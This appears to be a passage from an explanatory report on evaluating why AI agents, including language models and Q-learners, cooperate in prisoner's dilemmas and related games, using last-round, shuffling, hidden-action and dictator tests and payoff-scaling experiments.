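| Action hidden from the partner | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates after good treatment | Cooperates after cooperation |
| Giving with no possible return | Keeps everything | Gives | Gives to those who have been kind | No clear prediction |

Any of the first three tests can expose self-interest, but none can distinguish a preference from a habit. An evaluator therefore needs several tests and has to check each time that the agent understood the situation.

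### Removing the future

The evaluator can remove the risk of losing future cooperation by using a one-shot game or announcing the last round of a repeated one. In a last round, the agent may still have its partner's earlier cooperation to reciprocate, which it can't have in a one-shot game. An agent that cooperates in the last round but not in a one-shot game probably has a preference for reciprocating or a habit of copying its partner.

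In *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996), Russell Cooper and colleagues compared how people played one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some subjects cooperated in the one-shot games, where they could not benefit from building a reputation. Subjects cooperated more in the repeated games, even though an altruist has the same reason to cooperate in both. Cooper and colleagues concluded that neither reputation nor altruism was sufficient by itself to explain the results.

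That comparison involves different games, in which subjects may also expect different things of their partners. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens avoided this problem in *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-Strategic Cooperation* (2012). Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and each round might be the last. Subjects chose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. The difference between a subject's two moves directly measured the effect of having future rounds, with the same partner and the same history. In two groups of subjects, the most common motive for cooperating was strategic. Cabral and colleagues' finding that most of their subjects were strictly selfish is consistent with this result.

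The last-round test can mislead if the agent does not recognize that the game is ending. Defecting in the last round requires only one step of reasoning, noticing that no round follows, whereas defecting from the start requires the whole chain of backward induction. Cooperation in round nine of ten is weak evidence of a preference, because a self-interested agent may not have reasoned that far back, or may expect that its partner has not.

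An evaluator can check whether an agent understands that it is in the last round by offering it an option that loses points now and earns points only in later rounds. An agent that takes the option has not understood that the game is ending, so its cooperation in that round proves nothing about its preferences. Reuben and Suetens's method also works well with language models, because an evaluator can present the same history twice and change only the sentence about whether another round will follow.

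### Language models in a known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest last-round comparison of language models. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, three versions with different payoffs, and public goods games. The models saw the full history and the number of rounds. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters and randomised both the letters and the order of the options.

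The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next table gives the rates, in per cent, for six of the models. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
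|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In round nine, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate. In round ten, Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of games and Gemini 3 Pro in none. Affonso cites a typical last-round rate of 10 to 20 per cent for people.

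Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits incentive-based cooperation well. It also limits how much weight, α, the model could be putting on its opponent's payoff. In the mildest of the four prisoner's dilemmas, T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so an altruist cooperates with a cooperator if α is at least (4 − 3)/(3 − 0), or one third. A model with a higher α would have cooperated in at least some last rounds, provided it expected its opponent to cooperate.

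The result for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something they pursue for its own sake, and reports that they still mention fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. But he cautions that they may not be inclined to use backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. The models did well on games that require several steps of strategic reasoning, which makes a lack of ability less likely but does not show that they used that ability here.

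The 57 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 (41 of 72 games) also combines very different situations. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defected, and met each one once per game. If Opus 4.6 reciprocated in round ten as it did overall, it would cooperate in 57 per cent of last rounds when about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Most of its last-round defections could therefore be retaliation rather than attempts to exploit the ending. Affonso's breakdown by opponent supports this reading. In the standard matrix, Anthropic's larger models cooperated in every round with an opponent that always cooperated, and far less with one that always defected.

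Simple altruism does not fit this pattern. In the standard matrix, an altruist that cooperates with a cooperator also cooperates with a defector, but Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its opponents' defections. An altruist might retaliate while rounds remain, to change its opponent's behaviour, but that would not explain defecting in the last round. A preference for reciprocity and a habit of copying the opponent both fit better, and the last-round test cannot distinguish them.

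Affonso has published the individual decisions, so a researcher could also separate the last-round results by game. In the four prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, but the cooperator always loses 3. A model with a preference of limited strength should stop cooperating as the gain grows, whereas a model following a habit should cooperate with cooperators in all four games.

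A diagnosis also applies only to the version tested. This table shows overall cooperation rates for successive versions in five product lines, all tested against the same types of opponent.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, earlier to later versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | 50.3 (GPT-4o), 38.5 (GPT-4.1), 6.3 (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, Nano | 15.1 (GPT-4.1), 1.5 (GPT-5) |
| OpenAI, full-size | 53.7 (GPT-4.1), 23.0 (GPT-5.3), 48.4 (GPT-5.4) |
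| Google, Flash | 8.3 (Gemini 2.0), 28.5 (Gemini 2.5), 56.8 (Gemini 3) |
| Google, Pro | 56.2 (Gemini 3), 35.7 (Gemini 3.1) |

The changes have no consistent direction, and even the update from Gemini 3 to 3.1 lowered the rate by 20 points. Affonso could not predict the changes from a model's capabilities or from what developers had announced about its training. An operator who upgrades a model therefore needs to repeat the tests.

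Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable because the two groups faced different opponents. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points below the larger Claude models, but the small models also played one another. Haiku 4.5's opponents had cooperated in half of the rounds it responded to, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6. Some of that difference will be due to the models' own behaviour, since cooperation encourages cooperation, but some comes from the choice of opponents.

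### Shuffling partners

One test is to give the agent a new partner every round and keep no records, so that a partner it defects on cannot punish it later. A self-interested agent should then defect, while an altruist still has the same reasons to cooperate. The advantage over announcing a last round is that the agent does not have to notice that a particular round is special.

Partners have to be shuffled thoroughly. In a small group, a defection can set off others and eventually come back to the agent that started it, so even strangers can have some incentive to cooperate. A drop in cooperation after shuffling doesn't prove that the agents are self-interested. Shuffling takes away the chance to repay a particular partner or get to know one, so agents that like to reciprocate, or that care more about partners they know, may also cooperate less.

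In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people, using human data that Montero-Porras and colleagues published in 2022. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and each game lasted 100 rounds. People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with shuffled partners. About half of their cooperation therefore depended on meeting the same partner again, whatever the reason.

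The models did not show the same fall. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions, Gemma 7B went from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent. The other two cooperated more with shuffled partners, including Phi Mini MoE, whose cooperation rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

Several details of the experiment count against concluding that three of these models have a robust preference for cooperating. Gao and Raffo told the models to maximise their own total points. An agent that understood this instruction and the shuffled condition would have defected, so the models either did not follow the instruction or did not work out what it implied. Cooperating was also always called "B" and always listed first, so a model that favours that letter or the first option would appear perfectly cooperative. This is a real possibility, since Tennant and colleagues' models changed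 their behaviour when the tokens for the two moves were swapped.

Besides changing the partner, the shuffled condition removed the history of the opponent's moves and gave the model an opponent without memory. Gao and Raffo reported no significance tests, because their data did not meet the assumptions of the tests they considered. A cleaner version would use the same history format in both conditions, swap the labels at random, and change only whether the listed moves came from the current partner or earlier ones.

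### Hiding the action

An evaluator can also keep the partner and the horizon the same but prevent anyone from learning what the agent did. If the agent cooperates only because others will respond, it should then have no reason to cooperate. A preference for others' outcomes should still give it a reason, because the partner receives the benefit either way.

Stephen Leider and colleagues used this method with people in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, a 2009 field experiment on networks of real friends. Participants decided how much to give to a friend or a stranger, who would learn who had made the decision in some cases but not in others. Participants gave friends 52 per cent more than strangers even when the friends would not find out. The prospect of future interaction added a further 24 per cent when the recipient gained more than the giver gave up. This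 fits the logic of repeated games, because friends can both gain from trading favours only if each favour helps the recipient more than it burdens the giver.

Both mechanisms therefore operated in the same people, and the experiment measured how much each contributed. This is more useful than assigning each person to one category. Evaluators of artificial agents can do the same by reporting how much cooperation remains and how much disappears when the action is hidden.

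Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tried a version of this test on five small open models. Three were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each trial was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. The researchers told the model either that future opponents would see its choice (the public condition) or that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded (the private condition).

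Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more in public than in private, and instruction-tuned models 3.9 points more. Reputation therefore mattered, but it accounted for only part of the cooperation. In control trials where the action was private and the models had no information about the opponent, reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and instruction-tuned models 20 per cent. These rates are rough because only ten of the 1,010 trials were such controls.

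The opponent's record had a much larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with opponents who had a good public score than with those who had a bad one, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. A self-interested agent in a private one-shot game should ignore the score, because defecting yields more whatever the opponent does. Yet cooperation generally rose with the score in private as well as in public, so the models behaved as if they had a taste for rewarding good conduct, or a habit of it. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against opponents with the highest possible score than against those just below it, which Jung and colleagues saw as a possible sign of opportunism.

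The evaluator can still see an action that is hidden from a language model's partner. The model may have learned that people read its answers, and it may cooperate for their benefit even if the prompt promises anonymity. Telling the model that it is unobserved also hints at the purpose of the test. Evaluators can reduce both problems by making anonymity an ordinary feature of the task, for example by using a pooled account that shows only total contributions. Conversely, a model that cooperates more in public may care about appearing cooperative without expecting any later reward, as people sometimes do.

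### Measuring giving with no possible return

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money, the recipient has no say, and no further rounds follow, so a self-interested player keeps everything. The game therefore measures altruism more directly than any prisoner's dilemma, where an agent's choice may also depend on what it expects its partner to do.

An experimenter can also estimate α from the agent's giving. Suppose each point the agent gives up is worth m points to the recipient. An altruist gives if αm is greater than 1, so an agent that gives when m = 3 but not when m = 2 has an α between 1/3 and 1/2. That is enough for the agent to cooperate in a one-shot donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where the threshold is 1/3, but not enough for mutual cooperation in the standard matrix, where the threshold is 2/3. If the same agent cooperates reliably in a repeated version of the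 standard matrix, its altruism alone cannot explain that cooperation.

To measure altruism, an evaluator has to use a game in which the recipient cannot respond. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the money in the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. A self-interested player who fears rejection would also make a generous offer, so these offers do not measure altruism. He also found that models with high cooperation rates did not demand less than others in bargaining, so generosity in one kind of game may not carry over to another.

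*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, a 2014 experiment by Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand, compared people's giving with their cooperation in repeated games where chance sometimes changed a player's intended move. Giving predicted cooperation only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Neither inequity aversion nor concern for the total payoff explained the common strategies better than a desire to earn money. The researchers concluded that people cooperated in these games mainly for long-term gain.

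When the incentives to cooperate are strong, selfish and generous agents both cooperate, so it is hard to tell them apart by their cooperation rates. An evaluator comparing several agents should therefore choose a δ below the grim-trigger threshold, where differences between the agents are more likely to reflect their preferences. Generous people may still have their preferences when cooperation can be an equilibrium, even if those preferences don't change what they do there.

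A language model's giving in a standard dictator game may reflect text about the game in its training data. Varying m helps detect this, because a model that repeats a familiar answer, such as an even split, will not respond to the price of giving as an altruist would. For agents trained in simulated worlds, the equivalent of the dictator game is a small test world like Hughes and colleagues' game, where pressing a button sent apples to a partner who could do nothing in return.

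### What estimates of an agent's strategy can add

An evaluator can also work out which strategy best describes an agent's moves. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against people. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, with δ = 0.8. Some participants could not communicate with the model, some could chat with it before each game, and others could chat with it before every round.

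The method compares the agent's moves with those each candidate strategy would have made, allowing for occasional errors. If the error rate is 3 per cent, as it was for GPT-5.2 without chat, each wrong prediction makes a strategy about 32 times (0.97/0.03) less likely relative to one that predicted the move correctly. The method then estimates which mixture of strategies best explains all the games.

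Without chat, the estimate was 90 per cent tit-for-tat. With chat before each game, it was 47 per cent tit-for-tat and 43 per cent grim trigger. With chat before every round, it was 64 per cent tit-for-tat, 23 per cent unconditional cooperation and 12 per cent win-stay lose-shift. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the differences to the moves the model faced, because people behaved very differently in the three conditions. They do not think that chat made the model change its strategy.

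The estimates are least reliable when cooperation is most successful. If neither player ever defects, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves, so the data cannot distinguish them. Only rounds after a defection are informative, and these made up 46.5 per cent of rounds without chat but only about 16 per cent in the two conditions with chat. GPT-5.2 rarely created such rounds by defecting first. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of games, and the person defected first in almost all of them.

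An evaluator can test which mechanism sustains cooperation by having a scripted partner defect at chosen points. If the partner defects once in round three and then returns to cooperation, a tit-for-tat agent will defect in round four and cooperate in round five. A grim-trigger agent will defect in both rounds, and an unconditional cooperator will cooperate in both. A single scripted defection provides more information than a long run of mutual cooperation, during which all three agents behave identically.

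Even a perfect estimate of the agent's strategy would show how it responds to its partner, not why. With these payoffs, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.35 and the risk-dominance threshold is about 0.65, so at δ = 0.8 a self-interested agent has good reason to reciprocate. A preference for reciprocity would lead to the same moves. Strategy estimates can rule out unconditional altruism if the agent reliably punishes defectors even when this achieves nothing, but telling the remaining explanations apart requires one of the four tests.

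When human participants could chat with their partner before every round, 40 per cent of those paired with GPT-5.2 appeared to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those paired with another person. The difference does not necessarily mean that people felt more altruistic towards the model, because it rarely defected first and so gave them few occasions to show whether they would punish defection. Anwar and Georgalos warn against treating the estimate as a clean measure of unconditional cooperation.

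### How instructions to maximise payoff affect the diagnosis

Experimenters usually pay people according to their points but leave them free to care about what others earn. Researchers who test language models often put the objective in the prompt instead. If a model told to maximise its own points defects in a one-shot game, it may only be following instructions, so researchers cannot tell from the result what it would do without that objective.

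This may help explain why Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, while the larger Claude models in Affonso's experiment often cooperated in the last round. Affonso used no system prompt, and the prompt he describes contained the rules, the history and a request for a move. A prompt that sets a selfish goal or names the prisoner's dilemma, which models know from textbooks, would make defection more likely.

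Prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Pro defected in every last round under the same prompt that Claude received, so a model can defect without instructions to be selfish. The last round also follows nine others, which gives a model that reciprocates a reason to cooperate that it would lack in a one-shot game. The studies also tested different models. To isolate the prompt's effect, researchers would have to change the stated objective while keeping the model and the game the same. Affonso planned to vary how the prompt framed the model's goal but did not do so at scale.

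An instruction to maximise payoff can also make a model look less capable of reciprocity than it is. Jung and colleagues told models to maximise their total score over 30 rounds, but the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often calculated the payoff for a single round instead. If p is the chance that the opponent cooperates, cooperating earns 3p in the standard matrix and defecting earns 4p + 1, so its calculation favoured defecting. This is correct for one round, but it ignores how defecting changes p in later rounds. One of the opponents always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but only 7.7 per cent of the time after the model had defected while it cooperated. Against that opponent, a single defection gains the model 2 points but loses it about 2.8 on average in the next round, even if it goes straight back to cooperating.

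The researchers then added a sentence reminding Qwen3-8B that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the game. The difference between its cooperation rates with generous and extorting opponents rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The payoffs and the stated goal had not changed, so the reminder must have affected how the model pursued the goal. Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model, barely responded. Without the reminder, Qwen3-8B had mostly failed to consider the later rounds, which an evaluator might have mistaken for an inability to sustain cooperation through incentives.

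To separate preferences from instructions, an evaluator can run the same one-shot game with no stated goal and again with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff:

| No stated goal | Told to maximise its own payoff | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates by default, but the instruction overrides it |
| Defects | Defects | No preference strong enough for these payoffs |
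| Cooperates | Cooperates | A preference that resists the instruction, or a failure to understand the game |
| Defects | Cooperates | Confusion, or a response to wording or labels |

The third result needs a further check. The evaluator can ask the model to state the payoffs for each pair of moves, then change those payoffs so that the move it has been choosing hurts both players. A model that still chooses that move is responding to something other than the outcomes.

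Measuring the default disposition shows what training has given the model, but this may not be what an operator needs to know. A company that uses a model to negotiate will probably instruct it to get good terms, and that instruction becomes part of the agent's objective. A model that cooperates by default but defects when told to maximise its own payoff may not cooperate out of preference in that job. The operator should therefore run all four tests with the exact prompt the agent will use, and repeat them whenever the prompt or the model changes.

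## Testing cooperation under changed payoffs and a changed horizon

A change in the payoffs can undermine one mechanism for cooperation and leave the other intact. From the thresholds in earlier sections, a self-interested agent with a grim-trigger partner needs δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) to cooperate, and an altruist needs α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) to cooperate with a cooperator in a single round. Both agents gain T − R in the current round by defecting. Later punishment, which depends on P, deters the self-interested agent, while the harm to the partner, which depends on S, deters the altruist.

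### The two thresholds side by side

In the donation game, T − P and R − S both equal b, so both thresholds are c/b. If c rises from 1 to 2 while b stays at 3, each rises from 0.33 to 0.67, and neither mechanism has an advantage. The two thresholds coincide whenever T + S = R + P. In other prisoner's dilemmas they can move separately, as these changes to the standard matrix show:

| Payoffs | Lowest δ, grim-trigger partner | Lowest δ for risk dominance | Lowest α, cooperating partner | Lowest α, defecting partner |
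|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| P raised from 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| T raised from 5 to 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| S lowered from 0 to −3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| R raised from 3 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All payoffs multiplied by ten | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Raising P makes punishment milder, so a self-interested agent must be more patient to keep cooperating. The choice of an altruist with a cooperating partner doesn't depend on P. Raising T makes cooperation harder for both, but the altruist's threshold rises much further.

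Lowering S means that defecting does a cooperating partner more harm, so a smaller α is enough to stop an altruist from doing it. But it also lowers the payoff from cooperating with a defector, so much that only an altruist with α of at least 1 would do so. An altruist with α = 0.5 is now in a stag hunt, and should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is at least 67 per cent likely to cooperate. The change does not affect a self-interested agent that is certain of its partner, but one with doubts needs a higher δ than before.

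An evaluator can use these differences to tell the mechanisms apart. Suppose a self-interested agent plays a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.6, and an altruist with α = 0.8 plays single rounds with a cooperator. Both cooperate in the standard matrix. Raising P to 2 makes only the self-interested agent defect, while raising T to 5.8 instead makes only the altruist defect.

Agents well above their thresholds keep cooperating through larger changes. At δ = 0.9, the self-interested agent cooperates until T exceeds 21. An altruist with α = 1 stops when T exceeds 6, but it is still acting on its preference, which is to maximise the pair's total payoff. Above that point T + S is greater than 2R, so the total is higher when one agent exploits the other.

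### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Both thresholds are ratios of payoff differences, so multiplying all payoffs by ten or adding the same amount to each changes neither. The same is true of the threshold for inequity aversion, β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

A fixed bonus for cooperating can stop working when the payoffs are scaled up. To sustain cooperation, it must be at least 2 in the standard matrix and at least 20 if every payoff is multiplied by ten. An agent with a bonus of 3 cooperates before the change and defects after it, although the game is strategically the same. Tennant and colleagues' penalty for defecting on a cooperator has the same weakness, and would no longer deter a payoff-maximising agent if the payoffs more than tripled.

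Altruistic cooperation can also fail when only one agent's payoffs change scale. Suppose a designer records the partner's payoffs in units ten times larger, so that a loss of 3 appears as 0.3. The altruist then needs an α of 6.67 instead of 0.67 to cooperate. A self-interested agent compares only its own payoffs, so a change in its partner's units doesn't affect its choice, provided the partner still reciprocates. Designers who combine rewards from different sources should check that the units match.

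### A shorter horizon

Shortening the game lowers δ but does not change the payoffs. In the standard matrix, a self-interested agent stops cooperating once δ falls below 0.5, while an altruist with α above 0.67 cooperates even at δ = 0.

The altruist's advantage depends on the harm following immediately. In a sequential social dilemma, the harm may come much later, as when an agent in Harvest picks the last apples in an area. Suppose an action gives an agent 2 now but reduces its partner's payoff by 3 after 100 steps. If the agent discounts by 0.99 per step, the partner's loss counts as only about 1.1, and the agent needs an α of about 1.8 to refrain. The effect of a short horizon on altruism therefore depends on why the horizon is short. Altruism is unaffected if the agents will soon part but the agent still cares fully about what happens to its partner afterwards. But an agent that discounts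 all later outcomes more heavily gives less weight to delayed harm as well as to its own future payoffs.

### Q-learners and people under twelve sets of incentives

Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learning algorithms with people while varying the payoffs and the horizon. They combined three values of R with four of δ and kept the other payoffs fixed. This table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, first for algorithms and then for people, and the thresholds for each column.

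| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.50 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 21 | 3 and 45 |
| δ = 0.75 | 0 and 19 | 0.4 and 60 | 31 and 68 |
| δ = 0.90 | 9 and 36 | 39 and 80 | 66 and 89 |
| δ = 0.95 | 38 and 52 | 55 and 83 | 60 and 88 |
| Lowest δ, grim trigger | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Lowest δ, risk dominance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Lowest α, cooperating partner | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Raising R lowers all three thresholds, so the increase in cooperation from left to right could come from either mechanism. The increase from top to bottom is more informative, because the payoffs and the lowest α stay the same within a column. At R = 40, people's cooperation rose from 21 to 83 per cent as δ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which simple altruism can't explain. Changing P would also have separated the mechanisms, but P was constant here.

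The algorithms needed much stronger incentives to cooperate than people did. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, δ is above both thresholds for repeated play. People cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds there, but the algorithms almost never did. Raising δ didn't always increase cooperation. At R = 48, raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced the algorithms' cooperation from 66 to 60 per cent, as more of them learned the alternating strategy, which cooperates only after mutual defection.

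The algorithms in the table gradually stopped exploring as they learned. When Kasberger and colleagues kept at least 5 per cent of moves random, cooperation became far more sensitive to the payoffs:

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.90, exploration fades out | 9 | 39 | 66 |
| δ = 0.90, exploration continues | 0 | 3 | 84 |
| δ = 0.95, exploration fades out | 38 | 55 | 60 |
| δ = 0.95, exploration continues | 0.4 | 74 | 92 |

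Continued exploration increased cooperation where incentives were strongest and removed nearly all of it where they were weaker. A plausible reason is that agents that keep trying both moves estimate the payoff from defection more accurately. Some of the cooperation in the original runs may therefore have survived only because the algorithms had stopped exploring.

For each run in these experiments, the researchers trained two newly created algorithms under one set of incentives until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or until training reached a billion rounds. They then turned learning off and measured 1,000 rounds of play. Each condition also used different people, some of them from other laboratories' experiments. The experiments therefore do not show what happens to existing agents when incentives change.

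The distinction matters because these algorithms base each move only on the previous round's moves. Suppose a designer trains a pair at R = 48 and δ = 0.90, freezes it, and then lowers the incentives to R = 32 and δ = 0.50. The frozen pair will play as before, even though new pairs trained under the lower incentives never cooperate. The table gives some indication of where the pair may end up if it resumes learning, but not of how long the decline would take or whether a pair that starts out cooperating ends up in the same place as one that starts from scratch.

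### Rewards that change during learning

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies peer incentives when rewards change while agents are learning. Peer incentives let agents add to or subtract from the rewards that others learn from. These adjustments apply to the current round, so they can make cooperation worthwhile without the threat of later punishment.

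The researchers compared four ways to adjust rewards:

- In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which raise the rewards of cooperators and lower those of defectors.
- In Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), each agent learns how much to reward the others, up to a fixed maximum.
- Inequity aversion penalises agents for being ahead or behind, with fixed weights β and φ.
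- In the researchers' own method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), agents exchange amounts calculated from their current rewards.

Their repeated prisoner's dilemma had T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. Under MATE, two cooperators each receive 2x extra, while a lone defector loses x and its partner gains x. Cooperating is best against a cooperator if x ≥ (T − R)/3 and against a defector if x ≥ P − S. The researchers used x = 1, which is just enough to meet both conditions. If all rewards are more than doubled, for example, cooperating with a defector no longer pays, and if they are more than tripled, cooperating with a cooperator no longer pays either.

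LIO's learned rewards have a similar limit. Their maximum in this game was 3, while the gain from defecting is 1 at the original payoffs and grows in proportion to them. If the payoffs more than triple, the gain exceeds even the largest learned reward.

The experiments also included Coins with two and four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. Over 4,000 training periods, rewards followed one of four schedules: they grew steadily to five times their original size, jumped to ten times that size at the start and then rose in steps, shrank to about 2 per cent of it, or swung up and down while shrinking. All agents' rewards changed by the same factor, so the ratios used to calculate the thresholds stayed the same whenever the factor was above zero.

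DRIVE maintained cooperation under the first three schedules. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever rewards were near zero, where all actions brought almost the same reward, and then recovered. MATE deteriorated in every combination of game and schedule except Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents with no peer incentives. LIO remained stable in four-agent Coins but deteriorated in the other games.

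A token that is too small explains MATE's failure when rewards grow, but not when they shrink, because x = 1 then more than satisfies both inequalities in the prisoner's dilemma. The tokens may have become so large relative to the game's rewards that they obscured what the agents needed to learn. A designer should therefore treat the inequalities as a minimum requirement and also test the learning process.

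### Why inequity aversion failed

Inequity aversion also failed in these experiments, although multiplying all rewards by the same number should not affect it. The chosen weights explain why. Altmann and colleagues used φ = 5 and β = 0.05, following Hughes and colleagues. The payoff matrices they report for their games imply much higher minimums for β:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Lowest β for mutual cooperation | β used |
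|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Coins, two agents | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Harvest, two agents | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator comes out 3 points ahead and receives a penalty of only 0.15, so defecting still brings a much higher reward than cooperating. Inequity aversion therefore failed in this game before any rewards changed. The large φ only made it riskier to cooperate first.

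Hughes and colleagues succeeded with β = 0.05 because their agents compared running totals of rewards. Altmann and colleagues give a payoff matrix for inequity aversion that is based on comparing rewards from a single round. If the agents in their experiments also compared single-round rewards, β had a far weaker effect than it did for Hughes and colleagues.

The researchers report that reward changes affected inequity-averse agents in Coins, which the weights alone do not explain. The agents learned from returns that the researchers rescaled to a standard size in each period. Because the inequity penalties grow and shrink with the rewards, the rescaling should have cancelled the change. But inequity aversion never outperformed learning without peer incentives in those games, so the reward changes had no gain in cooperation to remove. A fair test would first choose a β high enough to produce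 cooperation, for example 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, and then change the scale of the rewards.

### What DRIVE depends on instead

A DRIVE agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its current reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current training period and returns the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and its neighbours make the opposite adjustment.

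In a two-player game, a lone defector reports T and its partner returns the partner's average reward minus T, so the defector ends up with the partner's average. If the defector has exploited the partner throughout the period, that average is S, and the two agents have in effect swapped payoffs. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. The calculation uses no fixed number, so it works at any scale.

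In the extreme case, the swap, an agent that defects once in a long run of mutual cooperation gets almost the same payoff as it would have by cooperating, because its partner's average is still close to R. The researchers chose the average so that agents would respond more to sustained exploitation than to single unlucky rounds.

DRIVE relies on honest communication to protect cooperation from changes in reward scale. In a two-player game, a defector keeps the full T if it doesn't report its reward or its partner doesn't reply. In larger groups, a defector that reports its reward is penalised as long as at least one exploited neighbour replies truthfully. But Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can cancel a deserved penalty or impose an undeserved one. Their theory also covers only changes that multiply everyone's rewards by the same positive number or add the same amount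 to them, so it doesn't cover, for example, a sensor that stops registering high rewards.

### Doubt about whether interests align

An agent may also be unsure whether it is in a social dilemma. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained reinforcement learners that met infrequently in games ranging from fully competitive to fully cooperative. Uncertainty about the game substantially reduced cooperation, even where cooperating was the best choice for everyone. Reputation and additional internal rewards both increased cooperation. Reputation corresponds to repeated-game incentives, since it affects how later partners respond, and internal rewards correspond to preferences, since they change the agent's objective.

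In a two-player public goods game, for example, each player can keep a point or put it in a pool that is multiplied by r and shared equally. At r = 1.5, a contributor loses 0.25 and its partner gains 0.75, so both thresholds are 0.33. At r = 0.5, a contributor loses 0.75 and its partner gains only 0.25, so the pair is worse off. A player that thinks the two values of r are equally likely expects to lose 0.5 and its partner to gain 0.5, which raises both thresholds to 1. An altruist with α = 0.5 would then keep its point, but would contribute if it knew that r was 1.5. Better information about the payoffs can therefore increase cooperation without changing the agent's preferences or the length of the game.

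### Language models respond to the size of the numbers

Language models read payoffs as text, so they may respond to changes that have no strategic meaning. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having five commercial models each play copies of themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a known end. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B-A22B.

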